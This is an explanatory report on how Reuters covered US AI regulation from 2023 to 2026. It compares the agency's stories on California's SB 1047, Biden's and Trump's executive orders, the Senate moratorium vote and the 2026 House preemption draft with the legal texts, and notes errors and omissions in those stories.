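# Reuters' coverage of US federal and state AI regulation, 2023 to 2026

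## What Reuters is and which events it covered

Reuters is an international news agency, or wire service. It sells its reports to other outlets, which may cut them or change the headline, so many people read Reuters without visiting its site. Paul Julius Reuter founded the agency in London in 1851, and the information company Thomson Reuters now owns it. In a description carried by The Independent, Reuters says it serves news organisations around the world, visitors to its own website, and financial professionals, who get the news through London Stock Exchange Group products.

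Between 2023 and 2026, Reuters covered the US debate over whether companies that build artificial intelligence should face binding rules, and whether those rules should come from the federal government or the states. Its main reporters on the subject were David Shepardson (based in Washington), Anna Tong, Jody Godoy, Courtney Rozen and Karen Freifeld.

### From alert to reprint

Reuters publishes several versions of the same story to serve both traders, who want news within seconds, and newspapers, which want a finished article. The April 2008 edition of the Reuters handbook describes the sequence. The first version is an alert, a single line in capitals of up to about 80 characters, which normally has to name its source. One of the model alerts reads "CAESAR STABBED - REUTERS WITNESS". A "newsbreak" follows within five minutes, or ten at most, and for unexpected news it should have no more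 than two paragraphs. A first update of about 200 words is due within the next half hour, and later updates can grow to 600 words as reporters add reaction and background. Each later update replaces the previous one on clients' screens, but the alert and the newsbreak remain.

The Reuters handbook told reporters to get the story into the first two paragraphs, because a newspaper may print only those and a website may show only those on its main page. Under separate Reuters guidelines, an outlet that runs a story more or less unchanged must name Reuters and keep the dateline and byline, while one that uses the material in its own article must give "reasonable attribution". For example, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web, relies on a Reuters report for its account of a draft bill.

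Some clients publish Reuters copy almost unedited. ThePrint, an Indian news site, states under its Reuters stories that they are generated automatically from the feed and that it takes no responsibility for their content. A mistake in the feed would go straight onto any site with this arrangement, quite possibly before an editor there had read it.

### Two versions of one veto

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, and Reuters published at least two very different stories about the veto.

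The earlier story, *California’s Gov. Newsom vetoes controversial AI safety bill, WSJ reports* (Dugar, 2024), is a two-paragraph summary of a Wall Street Journal report. According to the story, Newsom vetoed the bill because it applied only to the biggest and most expensive models and left others unregulated. The Journal attributed this reason to "a person with knowledge of his thinking". ThePrint carried the Reuters story through an automatic feed.

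Reuters then published its own sixteen-paragraph report, *California governor vetoes contentious AI safety bill* (Shepardson and Tong, 2024), which does not mention the Journal. It quotes Newsom directly, along with Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, and Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group that praised the veto. The editor Marguerita Choy worked on both versions, which suggests that the desk treated them as a single running story.

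The switch is still visible in the reprints. ThePrint published the two stories as separate pages, and the earlier page has no note that a fuller account followed. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, has the later text and headline, Reuters' *California governor vetoes contentious AI safety bill*, but the page's web address still contains "wsj-reports". The site evidently published the first version there and then replaced it with the second. CNN ran a copy credited to Reuters (2024) that opens in the same way, but its second paragraph is about the experts whose help Newsom had sought, while the second paragraph in ThePrint and The Star gives his objection to the bill. CNN may have used an earlier update, or one of its editors may have changed the text.

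The first version was correct, since Newsom's veto message did complain that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Newsom argued that this focus might give Californians a "false sense of security" about how far the law controlled AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) put that phrase near the top. The Reuters replacement dropped this reason and instead reported his objections that the bill ignored whether a system operates in high-risk settings and that it lacked an empirical basis. The short and long stories therefore explained the same veto differently. The 2008 Reuters handbook tells reporters to carry the facts of earlier stories into each new update, but its stated concern is that old updates disappear from the screen, whereas newsbreaks stay there.

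News agencies call relaying a rival's report a "pickup". Under the 2008 rules, a reporter must name the rival, make every effort to check the report and, if confirmation fails, make clear in the story that Reuters tried. Dugar named the Journal in the headline and text but didn't mention trying to confirm its report. This may be a small lapse, or Reuters may have relaxed its practice, since its later *Standards & Values* mentions only clear attribution for pickups. *Former employees raise concerns about Reuters' speed over accuracy slip-ups*, on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, describes a debate at which former staff said Reuters had, in at least two cases, repeated inaccurate stories from other media without first checking primary sources.

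### The rules Reuters sets itself

The oldest of these are the Trust Principles, which date from 1941, when two British newspaper bodies owned Reuters. Thomson Reuters' *The Trust Principles* lists five. No one "interest, group, or faction" may ever control Reuters. The company must preserve its integrity, independence and freedom from bias, and must supply unbiased and reliable news. The other two principles are more commercial. The company must give due regard to the many interests it serves besides the media, and must keep developing its products to stay a leader in the business.

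When Reuters became a public company in 1984, its directors and shareholders set up a separate company to guard the principles. That company's directors, 14 to 18 trustees, must ensure compliance as far as possible, and Thomson Reuters must seek the company's consent before selling the news business. The trustees need to meet only twice a year, and reporters and editors do the daily work of keeping bias out of stories.

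According to the Reuters standards page, reporters should "take no side, tell all sides", which does not always mean giving each side equal space. Words such as "fears", "hopes" and "insists" can suggest a preference, as can the phrase "failed to comment". Any opinion in a story needs a named source, and a story that quotes an official or analyst from Thomson Reuters must identify the connection.

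An unnamed source is a person whose identity the reporter knows but does not publish. Reuters permits unnamed sources when the information matters to markets or the public and nobody will give it on the record. It publishes news from a single unnamed source only in exceptional cases, where a trusted person has direct knowledge, and such a story needs special authorisation. The 2008 Reuters handbook calls for two or three such sources as a rule, forbids empty labels like "informed sources", and bars unnamed people from making allegations or attacks, with a narrow exception for senior officials stating policy. These rules cover people who talk to Reuters. In the first veto story, the unnamed source had talked to the Journal, and Reuters presumably did not know who it was.

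Reuters has three procedures for handling mistakes, which it filed with the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) and which appear in IFCN's *Criteria 6.5*. A correction fixes an error of substance, such as a wrong figure or a misquotation that changes the meaning. A "refile" fixes a typing error. A withdrawal, or "kill", removes a story that is too wrong to correct. Each needs a line at the top giving the reason. Editors may not use an update to overwrite a mistake, and an update that follows a correction gets a new story number so that clients can still see the corrected version.

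These rules bind Reuters but not the outlets that republish its stories. When Reuters withdraws a story, its online desk removes every version from its own websites and asks online customers to remove it too. Customers may do so slowly or not at all. If The Star handled a corrected story as it handled the veto, the error and most signs of it would disappear. On ThePrint, the error might remain for years beside the corrected text. An uncorrected reprint is therefore poor evidence that Reuters failed to correct a story.

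### Orders, bills and state laws

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can specify in a statute which state rules it displaces. Because an executive order is not a statute, a president who dislikes state AI laws can tell agencies to fight them but needs Congress or the courts to get rid of them.

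- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047.
- 20 January 2025: President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip from a budget bill the moratorium, a proposal, at first for ten years, to stop states from regulating AI.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.
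- 20 March 2026: The White House published a framework for federal AI legislation.
- 4 June 2026: News emerged of a House draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years.
- December 2026: State AI laws remain in force, and Congress has enacted no general preemption of them.

The March 2026 framework is a set of recommendations to Congress and has no legal force. According to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026), it covers children's safety, energy costs, intellectual property, censorship of lawful speech, and education and jobs, and it recommends relying on existing agencies rather than a new AI regulator. It also recommends that Congress preempt state AI laws that are unduly burdensome or conflict with federal policy. States would keep certain generally applicable laws and control over their own purchase and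 use of AI. Morgan Lewis thought broad preemption would be hard to get through Congress, since a bill would need Democratic votes and many lawmakers were sceptical of overriding the states.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the House draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Preemption also had opponents in both parties. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*. The December 2025 order did little to deter the states. By mid-June 2026 the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money under the order, and state legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026),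 an Associated Press story republished by ABC News.

Three states now have laws aimed at the developers of the most advanced models. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

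In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on the draft that Stan described, drawing on Reuters, which would let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A day after that article, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. Late that month, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections was a weak one on electricity costs. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, argues that the elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

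### Testing the coverage

Testing a Reuters story for accuracy means comparing it with the order or bill it describes, and then with what happened later. Slant, a consistent tilt towards one side in the choice of facts, speakers or words, is harder to test because it takes more judgement. The evidence for it is whom the reporters quote, how they word the dispute, and whether the coverage fits the interests of the company that owns Reuters. The stories examined here are a selection of Reuters' coverage of AI regulation, so any count applies only to them.

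## Reuters' reports compared with the orders and bills

### Biden's 2023 order

On the day Biden signed his AI order, Mason, Hunnicutt and Alper (2023) reported for Reuters that developers of AI systems posing risks to national security, the economy, public health or safety would have to share safety test results with the government "before they are released to the public". Most readers would take this to mean that a company must finish a model, test it and give the government the results before releasing it.

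Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 worked differently. The Federal Register (2023) published the official text two days later. In it, Biden gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. These models have a wide range of uses and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy, or public health or safety. Companies had to report "on an ongoing basis" on their current and planned training, who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour.

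Section 4.2 did not tie these reports to a release date. A company planning a large training run had to report it long before it had a model to release, and the duty continued afterwards. But the section did not forbid a company from releasing a model before the government had seen the test results.

Reuters also left out the criteria for who had to report. Until the Commerce Department set its own, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It applied whether or not anyone had shown the model to be dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report too. A reader of the Reuters story could easily have thought that a small company selling medical software would have to send in its test results.

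The pre-release wording seems to come from the White House fact sheet that accompanied the order, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), rather than from the order itself. According to the fact sheet, companies must notify the government when they train a risky model and must share all red-team results, and these measures will make AI systems safe "before companies make them public". The quoted phrase describes the policy's aim, but Mason and colleagues made it part of the duty, which is slightly wrong. They also left out the notice at the training stage, which would have shown readers that reporting started much earlier.

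Speed probably explains the first version. Investing.com's copy of the story was published at 5:03 a.m. and last updated at 7:46 p.m. By the evening the reporters evidently had more than the fact sheet, because they quoted a call to "evaluate AI systems for IP law violations", a phrase the fact sheet does not contain. They may well have had the order by then and not gone back to the sentence about testing. The passages they took from the fact sheet on watermarking and on discrimination by landlords are accurate.

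### The revocation in January 2025

*Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (Shepardson, 2025) repeated the sentence about testing in the past tense, although the order's official text had been public for more than fourteen months. News agency reporters often reuse background paragraphs from earlier stories, which saves time but also repeats old mistakes.

Shepardson correctly reported that Trump had revoked Biden's AI order and left in place a separate Biden order on power for AI data centres. In the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a letter to the Speaker of the House, Trump confirmed that Executive Order 14148 had revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025. The story did not mention that the AI order was one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda that Trump rescinded in the same executive order, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful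 Executive Orders and Actions*. Readers who knew this might see the revocation less as a considered decision about AI and more as part of a general clear-out, although the Republican platform had promised it, as Shepardson pointed out.

More importantly, Reuters did not say how much of Biden's order was left to revoke. Much of the order had told agencies to study AI and write reports, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* described that work as done. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, told the paper that the order's work was complete "whether or not it's rescinded". But the duty to report on powerful models was still in effect. Shepardson therefore gave most prominence to a part of the order that the revocation did change, though readers could not tell that from the story. The comparison is a little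 unfair to Reuters, because its story went out within an hour or so of the news, while the Inquirer's came later, after Trump had spoken about AI again the next day.

The Inquirer also described the duty as sharing details with the government before companies released their systems. Reuters was not alone in its misreading.

### Which models SB 1047 covered

The mistake over California's SB 1047 is more serious because it concerns who would have had to obey the law. Tong (2024) wrote in *Contentious California AI bill passes legislature, awaits governor's signature* that the bill mandated safety testing for many leading models with development costs above $100 million, "or those that require a defined amount of computing power". A month later, Shepardson and Tong used almost the same sentence in their story on the veto.

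Under the enrolled bill, the final text that both houses passed and sent to the governor, a model was covered only if it met both tests. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defines a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, "the cost of which exceeds one hundred million dollars". From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the cost test would have stayed, adjusted for inflation.

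There was a separate rule for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. A developer who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model. Here too the bill required both. Four hypothetical models show the difference:

| Hypothetical model | Operations | Computing cost | Within Reuters' description? | Within the bill? |
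|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 5×10^25 | $150 million | Yes | No |
| Trained from scratch | 2×10^26 | $60 million | Yes | No |
| Trained from scratch | 2×10^26 | $150 million | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuned from a covered model | 4×10^25 | $12 million | Unclear | Yes |

The second row matters most for the future because, if computing gets cheaper, more developers will be able to pass 10^26 operations for less than $100 million. The bill's cost test would have excluded them, but the law as Reuters described it would have covered smaller developers each year.

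Reuters also wrote of models that cost more than $100 million "to develop". The bill's threshold covered only the cost of computing, at average cloud prices. A model that required $70 million of computing and another $50 million for salaries and data would cost $120 million to develop but fall below the threshold.

### The shutdown duty, the auditors and the state board

Tong wrote that developers of AI software operating in the state would need to "outline methods" for turning off their models, "effectively a kill switch". "Outline" understates the shutdown duty. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to be able to shut it down promptly and had to describe in a written safety protocol when it would do so. The shutdown covered training and any copies the developer controlled, but not copies that others had downloaded and were running independently. "Developers of AI software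 operating in the state" is also far too broad, since nearly all of them would never have trained a covered model.

Tong was right that the bill required outside auditors, which developers would have had to hire every year from January 2026. The bill did also protect whistleblowers and let the attorney general sue. The veto story left out the auditors and said the bill would have created a state entity "to oversee the development" of frontier models more capable than any in existence. The bill does not define frontier models that way. It would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, mainly to approve regulations and guidance written by another state agency, including updates to the computing thresholds. "Oversee" overstates the board's role, though its decisions would have affected which developers the law covered.

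The headline on the August story was also a day early, though Tong explained in the first sentence that the bill still needed one more vote. The enrolled text records the Assembly's vote on 28 August and the Senate's on 29 August.

Neither Lincoln Daily News's copy of the August story nor ThePrint's copy of the September veto story has a correction line. Given how clients handle Reuters copy, that alone is weak evidence that Reuters made no correction. The better evidence is that Tong, who wrote the August story, shared the byline on the veto story, which still had the mistaken "or". It seems unlikely that she would have repeated the mistake if Reuters had corrected the August story.

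### What the Senate struck in July 2025

*US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (Morgan and Shepardson, 2025) reported the vote correctly. The Senate Press Gallery's log (2025) shows that senators adopted Marsha Blackburn's amendment by 99 to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, with Thom Tillis voting no. It is harder to say whether the provision they struck was a "10-year federal moratorium on state regulation", because the proposal had changed several times.

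The moratorium began in the House as a ten-year ban on most state AI laws, with no way for states to opt out. A committee text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) put it in a section that also gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with AI. The House passed the moratorium in May.

The Senate Commerce Committee published a different version on 5 June, which attached a condition to federal funding instead. To receive certain money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), a federal fund of about $42 billion for internet access, a state would have to refrain from regulating AI for ten years. At the end of June, Blackburn and the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, agreed to cut the period to five years. They also agreed to let states keep some laws, such as those protecting children online, if these did not place an "undue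 or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn then withdrew her support. Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* gives the same sequence as Reuters, so the five-year version had already collapsed when the Senate voted.

"10-year" was therefore correct, but "federal moratorium" fits the House version much better than the one the senators removed. Morgan and Shepardson acknowledged this in their fifth paragraph, writing that the Senate version would "only" have kept states that regulate AI from tapping a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. The Associated Press described the Senate version more accurately. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) opened with a proposal to "deter" states from regulating AI for a decade, a verb that fits a funding condition. Still, Reuters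 used the common label. Maria Cantwell, who co-sponsored the amendment, also called it a ten-year moratorium in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

### How much broadband money was at stake

By using "only" in that fifth paragraph, Reuters treated as settled a question on which people in Washington disagreed. Under the narrow reading, the condition applied only to the new $500 million, and a state that turned the money down could regulate AI as it liked. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* describes even the June draft in terms of $500 million in newly appropriated BEAD funds.

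On the wide reading, the condition threatened the whole program. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the measure, pointed out that the committee's first draft put the moratorium directly into the law that authorises BEAD. Two days before the vote, an opponent told the Senate that the measure's supporters were holding broadband money "hostage", and two Democrats filed amendments to protect the program, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (2025). Axios' *Senate strikes AI moratorium* (2025) lists the risk to popular internet grants among some Republicans' objections.

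The two readings give a state very different incentives to comply. The Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* puts the program at $42.45 billion for 56 states and territories, an average of about $758 million each. The new fund would average about $9 million each. A state might well give up $9 million to keep its AI laws, but very few would give up $758 million, so for the rest the condition would have worked much like a ban.

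By November 2025 Reuters had moved closer to the wide reading, at least for the early text. Reuters' *Trump considering executive order to preempt state AI laws* (2025), mainly about a draft of the order that Trump signed that December, reported that an "initial version" of the measure would have blocked states that regulate AI from the $42 billion BEAD program. Strictly, the initial version was the House's, which did not involve BEAD. If Jody Godoy, who wrote the story, meant the first Senate draft, the sentence is defensible on the Center for American Progress's account, but on Reason's it overstates the money at stake by a factor of 84. The July and November stories can both be right if senators narrowed the condition during June. But Godoy stated a disputed point as fact and did not mention that the House had passed an outright ban.

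### The June 2026 House draft

Reuters reported the Obernolte-Trahan draft under a headline about prohibiting state AI rules. Section 121, the clause in question, would bar states from establishing or enforcing a law "specifically regulating the development of any AI model", according to the law firm McGuireWoods' analysis, *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The clause would expire three years after enactment and would exempt laws of general application, common-law remedies and any law on the use or deployment of AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. A state could still, for example, regulate how employers use AI to screen job applicants.

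The laws the clause did cover were important. According to a document from Trahan's office that Roll Call quoted, it would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data and would "federalize" the laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards that replaced them. Some AI safety groups argued that in practice the clause would apply more broadly than its wording suggests. The headline was therefore nearly accurate for readers who care mainly about rules for the largest developers, but it badly misled those interested in state AI law generally.

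Unlike the Reuters headline, Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) and Roll Call's headline both include the time limit. Neither mentions that the clause covered only model development, so the Reuters headline was no worse than theirs on scope.

The text was also a discussion draft, and the sponsors wanted comments on it before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Seven weeks later Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia describes as drawn from the broader draft (*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

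### Which errors mislead most

The "or" in the SB 1047 stories is the worst of these errors. Readers could not catch it from anything else in either story, and the first story appeared while Newsom was still deciding whether to sign the bill. The error also made the bill look broader than it was while opponents were arguing that the bill would drive AI companies out of California.

The June 2026 headline ranks second. Readers who opened the article could look there for the limits, but many people see only the headline in a feed, and this one would leave them thinking that Congress might wipe out all state AI law. The November 2025 sentence about BEAD ranks below it because one reasonable reading supports that sentence, and it was background in a story about something else.

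Reuters' 2023 description of the reporting duty as pre-release was less harmful. The timing was wrong, but readers still learned that developers of risky AI had to give the government their test results, and the missing threshold probably misled them more. The phrase "10-year federal moratorium" mattered even less, because the same story explained the funding condition four paragraphs later. The revocation story left out the work agencies had already finished, which is forgivable in a report written that quickly.

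## Reports based on unnamed sources and on lobbying

Some of Reuters' reports on AI rules relied on unnamed sources or on documents readers could not see. The most important of these reports described President Trump's order against state AI laws three weeks before he signed it.

### The leaked draft

On 19 November 2025, Jody Godoy and Karen Freifeld reported for Reuters that Trump was considering an order that would "seek to preempt" state AI laws through lawsuits and by withholding federal money. They cited a draft that Reuters had seen.

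The Information, a technology news site, probably reported the news first. NBC News' *Trump administration drafts an executive order to challenge state AI laws* credits it with the first report, and Drew wrote in *What's Next for State AI Laws After Trump Order* that The Information had reported the plan that Wednesday, the day of the Reuters story. Fox News credited the Washington Post, but only for reporting the plan to have the Justice Department sue states. Reuters did not claim to be first, and it had the document, so it did not need to rely on another outlet's account.

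Readers could soon check Reuters' report against the full text of the draft, which Transformer published in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. That article noted that The Information, Reuters and Semafor had already reported on the draft. Every phrase that Reuters quoted from the draft appears in *Rumored Trump EO*, a transcription that a user of the forum LessWrong made with ChatGPT.

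Reuters cut one quotation from the draft short. It reported that the new AI Litigation Task Force would challenge state laws that interfere with interstate commerce, conflict with federal regulations "or are otherwise unlawful", but left out the next words, "in the Attorney General's judgment". Those words gave the attorney general more freedom to choose which laws to challenge. The omission matters little because a court would still have made the final decision.

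A bigger omission is that Reuters mentioned only broadband funds, when the draft also told every agency to consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants (those it has some freedom to award). Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, puts federal grants to state and local governments at about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary. Agencies could probably have withheld only a small part of that, but a state official would not have learned from Reuters that grants outside broadband were under review.

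### What changed before the signing

The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the order that Trump signed on 11 December. The table compares the order with the draft and the November story.

| Subject | Reuters in November | Leaked draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task force | Would challenge state AI laws | Same | Same, but for laws inconsistent with the order's policy |
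| Commerce review | Would review state laws | List laws that conflict with the policy | List "onerous" laws that conflict, and optionally laws that help innovation |
| Broadband money | Withheld "in some cases" | Only "non-deployment" funds | Only "non-deployment" funds |
| Proposal to Congress | From David Sacks and James Braid | From the AI adviser (Sacks) and the legislative director (Braid) | From the AI adviser and the science adviser, with exemptions |
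| States criticised by name | California and Colorado | California and Colorado | Colorado |

The final order kept the main provisions, which Reuters had described correctly. The White House mostly changed the tone, removing the attack on California's disclosure law and the warning that Colorado's law might force developers to "embed DEI" in their models, both of which Reuters had quoted. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* (2025) also reported that the language was milder and the broadband restriction remained.

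The exemptions were the main substantive change. The advisers' proposal to Congress could not preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centres, or rules on a state's own purchase and use of AI. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) attributes the exemptions to pressure from Republican states such as Florida. They apply only to the proposal, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, although Sacks told reporters that the administration would not oppose such laws.

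Reuters' account of the signing was probably less accurate than its account of the draft. *Trump threatens funding for states over AI regulations* (2025) ran without a byline in Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper. It is very likely Reuters copy, perhaps with local editing, because much of its first sentence reappears almost word for word in a June 2026 Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*. According to the December article, the order directed the Commerce Secretary to block states with conflicting laws from the $42 billion BEAD fund.

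The order covered only BEAD's non-deployment money, which states had planned to spend on things other than building networks. Bullock puts this at more than $21 billion, and Gibson Dunn at about $20 billion. The December story therefore gave roughly twice the sum actually at risk. The November story's phrase "in some cases" was vague but safer. The December story also left out that the Commerce Department could withhold the money only as far as federal law allowed, and that the department had already withdrawn its approval for this spending in June.

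The December text also wrongly described Colorado's law as an attempt to keep "discriminatory language" out of AI models. The law concerns discrimination by algorithms, such as those in software that helps employers choose between job applicants. Godoy had described it correctly three weeks earlier.

By June 2026 Reuters had gone back to the general phrase "federal broadband funding". It repeated Trump's threat but did not say whether he had carried it out.

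### The report of a pause

On Friday 21 November, Freifeld reported in Reuters' *White House pauses executive order that would seek to preempt state laws* that the White House had put the draft order on hold. She cited "two sources" and did not say who they worked for. That description is even less informative than "informed sources", which the Reuters handbook forbids. The White House had no comment. Politico's sources had expected Trump to sign as early as that Friday, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump could sign executive order to preempt state AI laws* (2025).

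Trump signed the order in December, twenty days later. Freifeld's report was consistent with this, since she wrote that the order was on hold and did not report that the White House had abandoned it. But her statement that the draft "would have tasked" the attorney general with creating the task force could have led readers to think it had been abandoned.

A pause is plausible because Republicans in Congress were trying to put preemption into the annual defence bill, and TechYes cites a Punchbowl News report that the order was the White House's backup plan if they failed. They failed in early December. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reported that the final bill omitted preemption and that nobody yet knew whether any order would match the leaked draft. Trump signed an order within a week.

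This is good circumstantial evidence, but it does not prove that anyone decided to stop work on the order. Officials often revise drafts, and the changes to this one could have taken three weeks without a formal pause. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) describes the draft as "apparently paused", so the law firm may have been relying on the same news reports. Freifeld's account is probably right, but it would be more useful if it explained why the White House stopped and what it was waiting for.

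PYMNTS attributed more to the two sources than Reuters had. According to its article *White House Pauses Draft Order Aimed at Challenging State AI Regulations* (2025), they told Reuters that the measure would have been an aggressive move to limit state authority. Freifeld attributed only the news of the pause to them, so PYMNTS readers could have mistaken an editorial judgement for inside information.

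### Why the order could not block state laws by itself

Reuters' "seek to preempt" was more careful than the headline on the Associated Press story about the signing. ClickOrlando, a Florida station's website, ran that story as *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025). "To block" can describe a purpose, but anyone who saw only the headline could have thought that state AI laws stopped applying that day. The story's first sentence was more cautious, describing an order "aimed at blocking" state rules, and the story also mentioned the threat to other grants, which Reuters had missed in November. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order to Limit State-Level AI Regulations* (2025) also used "aimed at blocking."

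They did not. "The President cannot preempt state laws through an executive order, full stop," said Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology in Tech Policy Press' *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*. Each part of the order depended on someone else:

- **The courts.** The task force would have to win its lawsuits. One argument in the order was that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), however, the Supreme Court held that a state law generally passes this test unless it deliberately favours the state's own businesses. An older test, from 1970, also forbids burdens on trade that are clearly excessive compared with the local benefits. Bullock expects the main state AI laws to survive both tests, though a law that exempted in-state developers might not.
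- **The Federal Communications Commission (FCC).** Trump told its chairman to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones. The FCC can preempt state law only where Congress has given it power, and neither Bullock nor Gibson Dunn found such a power over AI developers.
- **The Federal Trade Commission.** It was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". A policy statement of this kind does not have the force of law.
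- **The states.** Withholding money leaves a law in place until the state itself changes it, so Reuters' phrase about preempting laws by withholding funds was loose.

The lawyers disagreed about how much the money would influence states. Gibson Dunn doubted that $20 billion spread across the country would change many states' plans, especially California's. Bullock thought the funding section was the part most likely to affect state laws, because poorer rural states need the money and even a delay of several years could discourage them. A total of $21 billion would average about $375 million for each of the 56 states and territories.

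The states also had a recent precedent in their favour. In early November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department could not require states to help enforce immigration law as a condition of its grants. The court found that the department had exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's limits on federal spending conditions. Bullock thought similar arguments might succeed against the AI order but was not sure.

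### OpenAI and California's labelling bill

Reuters also obtained a letter that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had written to Buffy Wicks, the California state assembly member behind AB 3211, a bill that would have made companies label AI-generated content. Tong reported on the letter in August 2024 in *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content*. Kwon wrote that new technology and standards could help people understand where online content came from. Tong contrasted OpenAI's support for AB 3211 with its opposition to SB 1047, which much of the tech industry also opposed.

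Later coverage supports the report about the letter. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* lists OpenAI among the bill's supporters, along with Adobe and Microsoft. It also reports that OpenAI had hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento that spring and had lobbied against AB 2930, a bill on discrimination by AI systems, as had Google, Meta and Microsoft. Tong mentioned that lawmakers had proposed rules against biased algorithms, but did not connect OpenAI with them. Her report showed OpenAI supporting one AI bill and opposing another, although it had opposed at least two. This made the company look friendlier to regulation than it does in KQED's article.

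The bill was also getting weaker. CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024) shows that an early version would have fined companies up to $1 million or 5% of their annual global revenue, whichever was greater. The version of 23 August limited fines to $100,000 for each intentional or grossly negligent violation. It also replaced a requirement for watermarks that were as hard to remove as possible with a broader one for "provenance data", information about where content came from. Readers could have judged OpenAI's support more easily if Tong had described these changes.

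AB 3211 had passed the Assembly 62 to 0, as Tong reported, but it never reached Governor Newsom. On 31 August, the last day of the session, the Senate moved it to the inactive file at Senator Gonzalez's request. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, called the bill too broad and complex to put into practice on a large scale. Newsom signed a related bill, SB 942, which required free tools for detecting AI-generated content.

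### Which AI companies wanted preemption

Tong's story dealt with one company and one letter, but when Reuters covered preemption, it usually summed up the industry's position in a sentence. In July 2025, Morgan and Shepardson wrote that "major AI companies", including Google and OpenAI, wanted Congress to take AI regulation away from the states. Freifeld added the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in November, and the December story added Meta. None of the three stories identified a particular letter, filing or speech as evidence of these positions.

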